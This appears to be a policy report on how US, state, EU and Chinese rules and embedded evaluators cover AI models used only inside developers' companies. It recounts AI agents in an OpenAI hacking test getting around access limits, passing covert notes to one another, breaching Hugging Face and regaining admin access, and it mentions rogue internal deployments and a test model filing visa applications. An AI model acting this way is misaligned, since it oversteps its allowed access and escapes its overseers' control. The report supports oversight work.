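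The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic called it narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for the government's position. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders cannot say who was right without a public account of the technical evidence.

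According to GovConWire, the government first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a limited group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the controls applied to foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The Commerce Department therefore used a power to restrict who inside a company may use a model, which nothing in section 3 does. But it did so only after a public launch, and only for the two released models.

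The government acted earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 24 June Sam Altman told his staff that the administration wanted the company to give the model to a short list of trusted partners first, with officials "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026) described this in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The heads of both offices are also consulted on the NSA's classified threshold.

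This was formally a request, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen the government force a competitor's best model off the market. WilmerHale had concluded that developers control their own launch dates. That was correct about the order, but within a month it described practice poorly. The firm had also warned that voluntary provisions might end up in government contracts and procurement standards, which would add to the pressure.

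The GPT-5.6 request shows that officials knew enough about an unreleased model to worry about it, even without a finished framework. They may have learned this through OpenAI's existing testing agreement, or the company may have told them. But their request was about customers, and no account of it mentions any limit on how OpenAI's own staff could use GPT-5.6 in the meantime.

The order may also affect foreign testers. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. If one could, a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute would get covered models after US agencies did, so allies that rely on early access would have less time to prepare before a launch.

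### Clayton's task force and the position in December 2026

In the autumn the administration turned from individual launches to how developers run themselves. On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Anthropic and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, they committed their companies to internal controls on model capabilities, a dedicated team to run those controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee. The controls could apply to a model from its first day of internal use, so the accord may be broader than the June order. But the auditors report to company boards, and the government announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally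 binding' safety commitments*.

Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

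The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" from the President's science advisers. "Model control and accountability" is vague but could cover internal models. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Kupor told Curi that rigid legislation could quickly become obsolete, and Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might let the industry set up its own regulatory body.

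The task force's most relevant project for unreleased models is an incident-reporting system that Michael is to build. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

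Incidents can be reported before a model is released. OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face breach to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, according to Nolan. Under a good reporting system, officials could have learned about that behaviour whether or not OpenAI planned to sell the model. But somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can report it, and a capable internal model that works as intended produces no incident to report, even if it is rapidly increasing its developer's lead.

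Another directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, could help to protect models at any stage, even if officials don't know what a particular model can do. The memorandum, which Trump issued on 5 June, directs defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could include joint testing and technical support.

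In early December 2026 the task force was less than halfway through its 120 days. No general federal rule required developers to tell national security agencies about an internal model. The 2023 order that had required reports on large training runs was no longer in force, and Congress had not passed a replacement. Voluntary disclosure could still work quickly, as it had when Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses.

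## Which laws already reach models used only inside the company?

Of the main AI laws in force, only California's SB 53 clearly imposes duties on developers for models they keep for internal use. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act probably covers many internal models too, but its text is ambiguous. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public. Even in California, officials get only the developer's summaries of its own risk assessments and have no routine way to check those summaries.

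| Law | Does it cover internal models? | What officials receive about them | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | The same kind of summaries, and a statement identifying the developer | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
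| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | Mainly a general safety framework | At any stage of a covered model's life |
| China's 2023 measures | No | Nothing | None |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its duties are mandatory, unlike the testing under Executive Order 14409. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

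The law covers models based on the computing power used to train them, not on whether they are released. A "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, so a helpful-only version of such a model counts too. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one. But most of the duties that matter for internal models apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that keeps all its models internal, as Safe Superintelligence may do, could earn too little to count as large, however capable its models became.

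SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, so a model that stays internal never needs one. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so a developer can hand a model to an outside tester without deploying it. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

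The law also requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not define that phrase. Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long staff have used a model, how much they use it, how closely it connects to other systems, or how far the company relies on it. The phrase applies only to this review, although they treat it as the threshold at which duties for internal use begin. The clauses on risk summaries and incident reports refer simply to "internal use", so the vagueness matters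 less than they suggest. A developer can also define the phrase in its own framework, and the state can then fine the developer for breaking its own rule.

A large developer's most important duty for internal models is to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another "reasonable schedule" in writing. The law does not list what a summary must contain, so a developer might comply without naming a model, describing its capabilities or giving the date when staff started to use it.

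A three-month schedule can also be too slow. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. On the default schedule, the company's next summary was due by 24 May at the latest, almost seven weeks after partners got the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo 2025, updated 2026), a legal analysis, quotes METR's estimate that internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones. That lead is shorter than in the best-dated cases, and officials might first hear of a model after its release. Other models stay internal for longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, so three-monthly summaries could have covered it at least once.

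The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 expressly allows state officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the federal government, but it does not expressly allow them to share the summaries. National security agencies might therefore have trouble getting the summaries, which are the part of SB 53's reporting that would interest them most.

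Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

California's SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour. The remaining category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the weights of the best model in California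 without the developer having to report it. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models might not qualify either, since the known damage was to computer systems. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority. It covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, which probably leaves out most engineers who use an internal model every day.

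The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as "large". Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines do not apply to them. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. This exception could matter for models built for the military or intelligence agencies, which are among the least likely to be released publicly.

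### New York's RAISE Act and the federal challenge

New York's law resembles California's because the state rewrote it before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article and moves the start date to 1 January 2027.

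New York's law uses California's definitions of "deploy" and "critical safety incident", and repeats the phrase "use it extensively internally". The main differences are in the reporting. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. As in California, developers must submit summaries of internal-use risk every three months by default, but in New York the regulator must agree to any other schedule. The regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, may pass the summaries to other government bodies, so federal agencies should find it easier to get them from New York than from California.

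Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but not its models.

The act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". This limit matters more for internal models than for released ones. A popular chatbot will have users in New York, but a developer could keep an internal model on servers outside the state and give access only to staff in California. New York's regulator might then have no right to be told about the model, even if it were the most capable in the country.

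As of early December 2026, the federal government does not seem to have sued over either law, but it has prepared to challenge state AI laws in general. A December 2025 executive order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. The Attorney General's memo to staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026), repeats President Trump's complaint that state rules create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

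In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The department argues that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no rules on discrimination, so a case against them would need other grounds. It would also take time because, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first refer a law, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction.

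Congress could end the state laws more quickly. Two House members, one from each party, drafted a bill in June 2026 that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. If that requirement did not cover internal use, the bill could remove the clearest American rules on internal models without replacing them.

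### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The AI Act is unclear on whether it covers internal use. Much of the dispute comes from its distinction between an AI system, such as a coding assistant, and the general-purpose model inside it. The Act applies to a system once its provider places it on the market or "puts it into service", and to a general-purpose model once its provider places it on the market. The rules on models contain the duties most relevant to powerful internal models, which are to assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

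In a memorandum from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act covers models used only inside the company. He starts with Article 3(11), which defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use, either to another user or "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives an internal coding assistant to staff in its European office seems to fit that definition.

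Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a developer's model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff usually need a system around a model to give it files, tools and permission to run code. Pistillo therefore thinks most internal models in real use would be covered.

He also finds support in two provisions on the Act's geographic scope. The Act covers organisations that use AI systems in the EU, which could include a foreign developer's European staff. It also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so it might apply if an American company ran an internal research system at home and sent the results to its European office.

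One argument against coverage is that few people would say a company has placed a model on the market by letting its own engineers use it. Pistillo concedes that reading the phrase to cover internal use would remove most of its difference from "putting into service". Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". If the developer never intends to sell the model, that exclusion might apply for as long as the model exists.

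Recital 97 also supports this side, because it exempts a developer's own model from the duties when the developer uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model that helps its researchers plan experiments meets both conditions.

Opponents of coverage can also rely on the Act's research exemptions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Stix and colleagues read this as covering only work done before internal use, so the exemption would end once staff started to rely on the model. But a developer could reply that staff use is a test before release, and the Act does not define when testing becomes use.

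Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes systems and models built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that this exemption is narrow. Drawing on EU chemicals law, it distinguishes small-scale scientific work under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. On this reading, a model built to study how neural networks work would be exempt, but one that helps to build the next commercial chatbot would not. Apollo accepts that the European Commission might read the exemption more broadly, to include research on the scale of CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

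Apollo's case seems strong for a general coding assistant that European staff use every day to build commercial products, because that work is product research and the assistant may well be essential to the product. The case is weaker for a model used only in experiments or during a few weeks of testing before release. It is also weaker if all the staff and servers are outside Europe. Both sides rely on Recital 97, which helps to interpret the Act but is not binding. Stix and colleagues themselves stress this limit when discussing a different recital.

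According to Pistillo, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. This suggests that the Commission does not think a model must leave the company to be covered. But the example presumably has to fit with Recital 97's exemption, so the status of AI research is unclear. Pistillo still called the whole question of coverage open in his 2026 version.

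### What the EU Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties for general-purpose models, and several major developers have signed it. Its safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market, and to continue developing or using it only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

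These commitments could change how a developer treats a model months before its European release. But the Code applies only to models already within the Act's scope, so it leaves open whether the Act covers a model the developer will never release.

The Code also gives officials some indirect information about internal use. When a signatory puts a model on the market, it must submit a report on how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. The report must also outline how the signatory plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The Commission could infer from the report that the developer was already using an unreleased model to help build its next product.

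The Commission gets much less information about a model that stays internal. Kwon and Casper found that it would mainly see the developer's safety framework, a general description of the developer's procedures. The detailed report on a model's capabilities is due only when the model goes on the market. Signatories must report serious incidents at any stage, but those reports cover what went wrong rather than how capable the model was beforehand.

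### China's 2023 measures

China's Interim Measures for generative AI are the narrowest of the laws here. They cover services offered to the public in China but not research or internal tools, according to Hogue-Spears in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a government security assessment and file its algorithm before opening to the public. Providers had filed 346 generative AI services by April 2025.

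These rules can be strict at release, but they would let a Chinese laboratory use a powerful model internally for years without filing anything. Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to extend the existing filing to cover advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities. That would make the check more relevant to security, but it would still happen only at release.

However, the Chinese government can find out about a model even when the measures do not require a filing. In the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

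### Kwon and Casper's study

Kwon and Casper's January 2026 paper is still the broadest comparison of these laws. They compared the texts of SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, and a federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They looked for ways an internal model could escape the oversight that lawmakers seemed to intend in each. SB 53 had only just taken effect, so they could not test what developers report or how regulators respond.

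They found that all four frameworks left some doubt about which internal models they cover. The federal bill is an example. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, whether or not they release anything. But it would enforce this by banning developers that don't comply from deploying their models, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. The ban would not affect a developer that ignored the department's requests but had no plans to release its model.

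Another weakness is that the laws rely on assessments made at particular moments, while internal models can change continuously. Developers have to release distinct versions to customers, who want a stable product, but staff may accept a model that changes every day. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on company code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria.

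California's regular summaries reduce this problem, but on METR's trend, the length of tasks that models can do grows by a factor of about 1.8 in the three months between summaries. The EU Code instead requires new assessments after certain changes, such as access to more tools. This better fits how internal models develop, but the developer decides whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment.

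The remaining gap is in what regulators know, which Kwon and Casper describe as a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers an activity, then demands information, checks compliance and penalises violations. To establish that a law covers an internal model, the regulator must know how much computing power went into training it, what it can do and how staff use it. The developer has that information, but the regulator cannot demand it before showing that the law applies. An official who does not know that a model exists also has little use for a power to request its weights.

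This problem is serious when the developer is unknown, but less so when it is famous. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and officials already know most of them. If the law allows it, a regulator can ask each company which models its staff use, without having heard of any particular model. A duty to report at regular intervals has the same effect, because the developer must report without being asked. SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore avoid part of the problem.

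What developers report under these laws is still hard to check. Both laws require summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither gives the regulator an independent way to find out what a developer left out. Outsiders learned of dozens of internal models at xAI only through the accidental leak in 2025. A short, accurate summary of risks might not have revealed how many there were.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does inside the company, such as performing work the company relies on, reaching sensitive infrastructure or running with reduced safeguards. This would match duties closely to risk, but regulators would again depend on the developer's account. They also consider a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model. That would be easier to verify, but it might cover a harmless model staff use heavily and miss a dangerous one they rarely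 use.

### What has changed since January 2026

Some of the gaps have since narrowed, at least on paper. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require an annual independent audit of large developers' compliance. Under the law, developers' frameworks must cover how they govern internal use, according to MeriTalk SLG, a news site on state and local government technology. An auditor could therefore check whether a company follows its own rules for unreleased models. Neither California nor New York requires an outside check of this kind.

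The Illinois audit duty may not start until 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives that date for both the audit and framework duties, and a date one year earlier for other parts of the law. But MeriTalk SLG gives 1 January 2027 for the framework duty.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A request about an internal model would be the most direct test of Apollo's reading, since the developer would have to either answer or argue that the Act does not apply.

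New York may be able to do the most without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the state's regulator write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. The regulator could use these powers to define "extensively", or to require a list of the internal models that staff use and the date they started using each one. California's law provides only for yearly recommendations on updating a few definitions, which include "frontier model" but not "extensively".

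## How do outsiders learn what a domestic developer has not released?

In July 2026, the public learned about an OpenAI research model because it had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI had never intended to release the model, and only a small number of its staff used it.

Outside evaluators, whistleblowers and developers' own reports can sometimes reveal a model before its public release. Evaluators gained much better access during 2026, but developers still largely decide what evaluators examine and can withhold much of the evidence from the public.

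### Who knew what in the Hugging Face breach

The breach happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI reconstructed the events in a technical report that August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents try to get around limits on internet access and start leaving notes for one another | Apparently nobody |
| About 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI sees some of this |
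| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 5 July | Another alert follows the failure of an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, once it detects the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
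| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity and connects it to the breach | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI had some information about the problem eight weeks before the public did. But one team saw the unauthorised activity in late May, and another handled the July alert. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response did not realise that agents were exchanging messages or understand why it mattered. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, told the software's maker about one of them, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

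Hugging Face detected the attack but could not identify its source. In its notice of 16 July, it described the language model behind the attack as "still not known" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It had also gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

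OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was a separate activity. Investigators then found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to discover its role.

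The first public account was also wrong about the model's status. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model". A week later, the company corrected this and said the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. In the meantime, a reader could reasonably have assumed that the model would soon go through the usual pre-launch tests.

Fuller information took another month to come out. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. A later Fortune (2026) article reported that by 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

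OpenAI also disclosed in its report that agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access to one of its systems on 19 July. That model came from the same family as Astra, and OpenAI did not intend to release it either. Outsiders learned about two such models in one summer, both because of a security incident.

### Which rules required notice

California's SB 53 clearly covered internal models that July, but its narrow definition of an incident probably excluded the breach. If the breach did count, OpenAI had 15 days to report it. A 15-day period starting on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models to the breach, would have ended on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public.

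One of SB 53's regular risk summaries could have covered the research model at the end of June, but only if OpenAI had assessed the model for catastrophic risk by then. Even so, the summary might not have named it.

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a shorter deadline: developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model played a part. In this case, the deadline was 25 July. However, the Code may not cover a model that never goes on the market, and the European Commission could not yet enforce the underlying rules.

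Data-breach laws in the United States and Europe also require notice, but they cover personal data and apply mainly to the organisation that held it. Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data when OpenAI came forward.

These AI incident deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or its model's role in it. Different teams at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem, but nobody had put them together, and a shorter deadline would not have changed that. A duty to report near misses, such as agents getting onto the internet without permission, could have produced a warning in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. It would probably also have produced many reports of trivial events, because models often try unintended shortcuts in training.

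### What a release-triggered review would have seen

In the weeks before the breach, outsiders were examining a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6. The government had just asked OpenAI to limit the model's launch, and on 26 June METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of one version, GPT-5.6 Sol. The next day, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the first alert about the hacking tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the breach, in a smaller role. A review of it could have given officials a rough idea of how well OpenAI's internal models could hack, since the research model was similar in scale. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work with other agents, and later identified persistence and unauthorised communication as two causes of the breach. A review of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have measured how strong these traits were in the research model.

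A review triggered by release would never have covered the research model itself, because OpenAI had no plan to give it to anyone outside the company. Officials could have learned about it in May or June only if OpenAI had chosen to tell them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the breach, because the problem arose much earlier. It also argues that testers cannot assess many risks by examining the model alone, because those risks depend on the procedures around it, such as how a company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. But OpenAI's timeline supports the conclusion, since one of the main failures was that staff did not share what they knew.

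### METR's assessment of internal models

Earlier in the year, METR had examined models inside four companies without waiting for a release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which advised METR on the agreements, adds that METR reviewed information about the companies' safeguards and wrote a private report for each company.

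METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. It did not claim to have found one. METR published the warning on 19 May, more than seven weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Such an assessment can therefore warn the public about a type of risk before it causes harm.

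METR's assessment covered February and March, so it could not have warned anyone about the research model, which came from training runs that OpenAI only began in May and June. METR also needed the companies' agreement, and xAI was not among the four it assessed. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter, argues that Congress should make such assessments mandatory. A legal requirement would cover companies that refuse, but assessors would still miss new models unless they returned every few months.

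The public also learns much less from this kind of assessment than METR does. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, staff refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only researchers working on the evaluation can see what it writes (METR (2026)). These precautions are sensible because a leak could help a thief or a competitor, but they mean an outside organisation can know about a model for months while the public and possibly the government do not.

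Sharing access with evaluators also gives attackers another target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public-facing systems in the other. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

### METR staff inside Anthropic

After details of the Hugging Face breach emerged, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore planned to show the evidence to outsiders, who would publish reasoned conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but announced "employee-like access" only for METR.

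Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their first assessment measured how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the increase was due to AI. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free.

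Testing one finished model could not have answered METR's question, because the pace of research depends on the whole company's work. METR was therefore able to warn outsiders before any harm had occurred, when the warning would otherwise have had to come from the developer.

The estimate, about twice the earlier rate of progress, was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. At 1.3 times, two years of progress at the old rate would take about 18 months. At 3 times, it would take eight months, which would leave a government much less time to prepare. Part of the uncertainty comes from which models are included. The figure was 1.9 times for Anthropic's own models, but 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

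Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, and the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says the company will not be able to silence the evaluators. But METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is how it could remove most of the key evidence.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. That is still better than trusting Anthropic alone. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other researchers cannot repeat an analysis if they cannot see its main evidence.

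### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", so the assessments could cover models that OpenAI never releases.

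| Evaluator and company | Scope | What it publishes | Company's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | First assessment: how fast models are improving and AI's part in it | Conclusions, with an account of important redactions | Can redact any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Two reports, including what Apollo could not assess | Can redact confidential information and must confirm statements by staff |
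| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, then monitoring | Its findings | Can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | An assessment of those tests | Can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, but it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Can redact confidential information |

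Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the clearest terms. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which should make it harder for OpenAI to hide a serious problem by claiming confidentiality.

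The other assessments are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training. METR can set its own priorities, but in the first phase it can do so only within one training run. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomed the extra help.

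In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

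The Hugging Face breach suggests that Von Arx's criticism matters. In late May, the most useful warning was something one team had noticed. An evaluator who could read staff messages or talk freely to researchers would have been more likely to come across it than one with access only to selected models and documents, unless the problem fell within the agreed scope. But OpenAI's own leaders had far more access and still missed the connection, so a small outside team could easily have missed it too.

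The announced scopes also do not include a list of every model that OpenAI's staff use. A research model with few users could fall outside all four assessments. Apollo has the right to explain its limits, so it could tell readers which models it had not examined, if it knew about them.

Time is another limit. If Apollo started when OpenAI announced the pilot, its four months would end in mid-March 2027. Apollo might find a problem early enough for OpenAI to fix it, but the public might not learn about it until after OpenAI had replaced the model.

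### Whistleblowers and resignations

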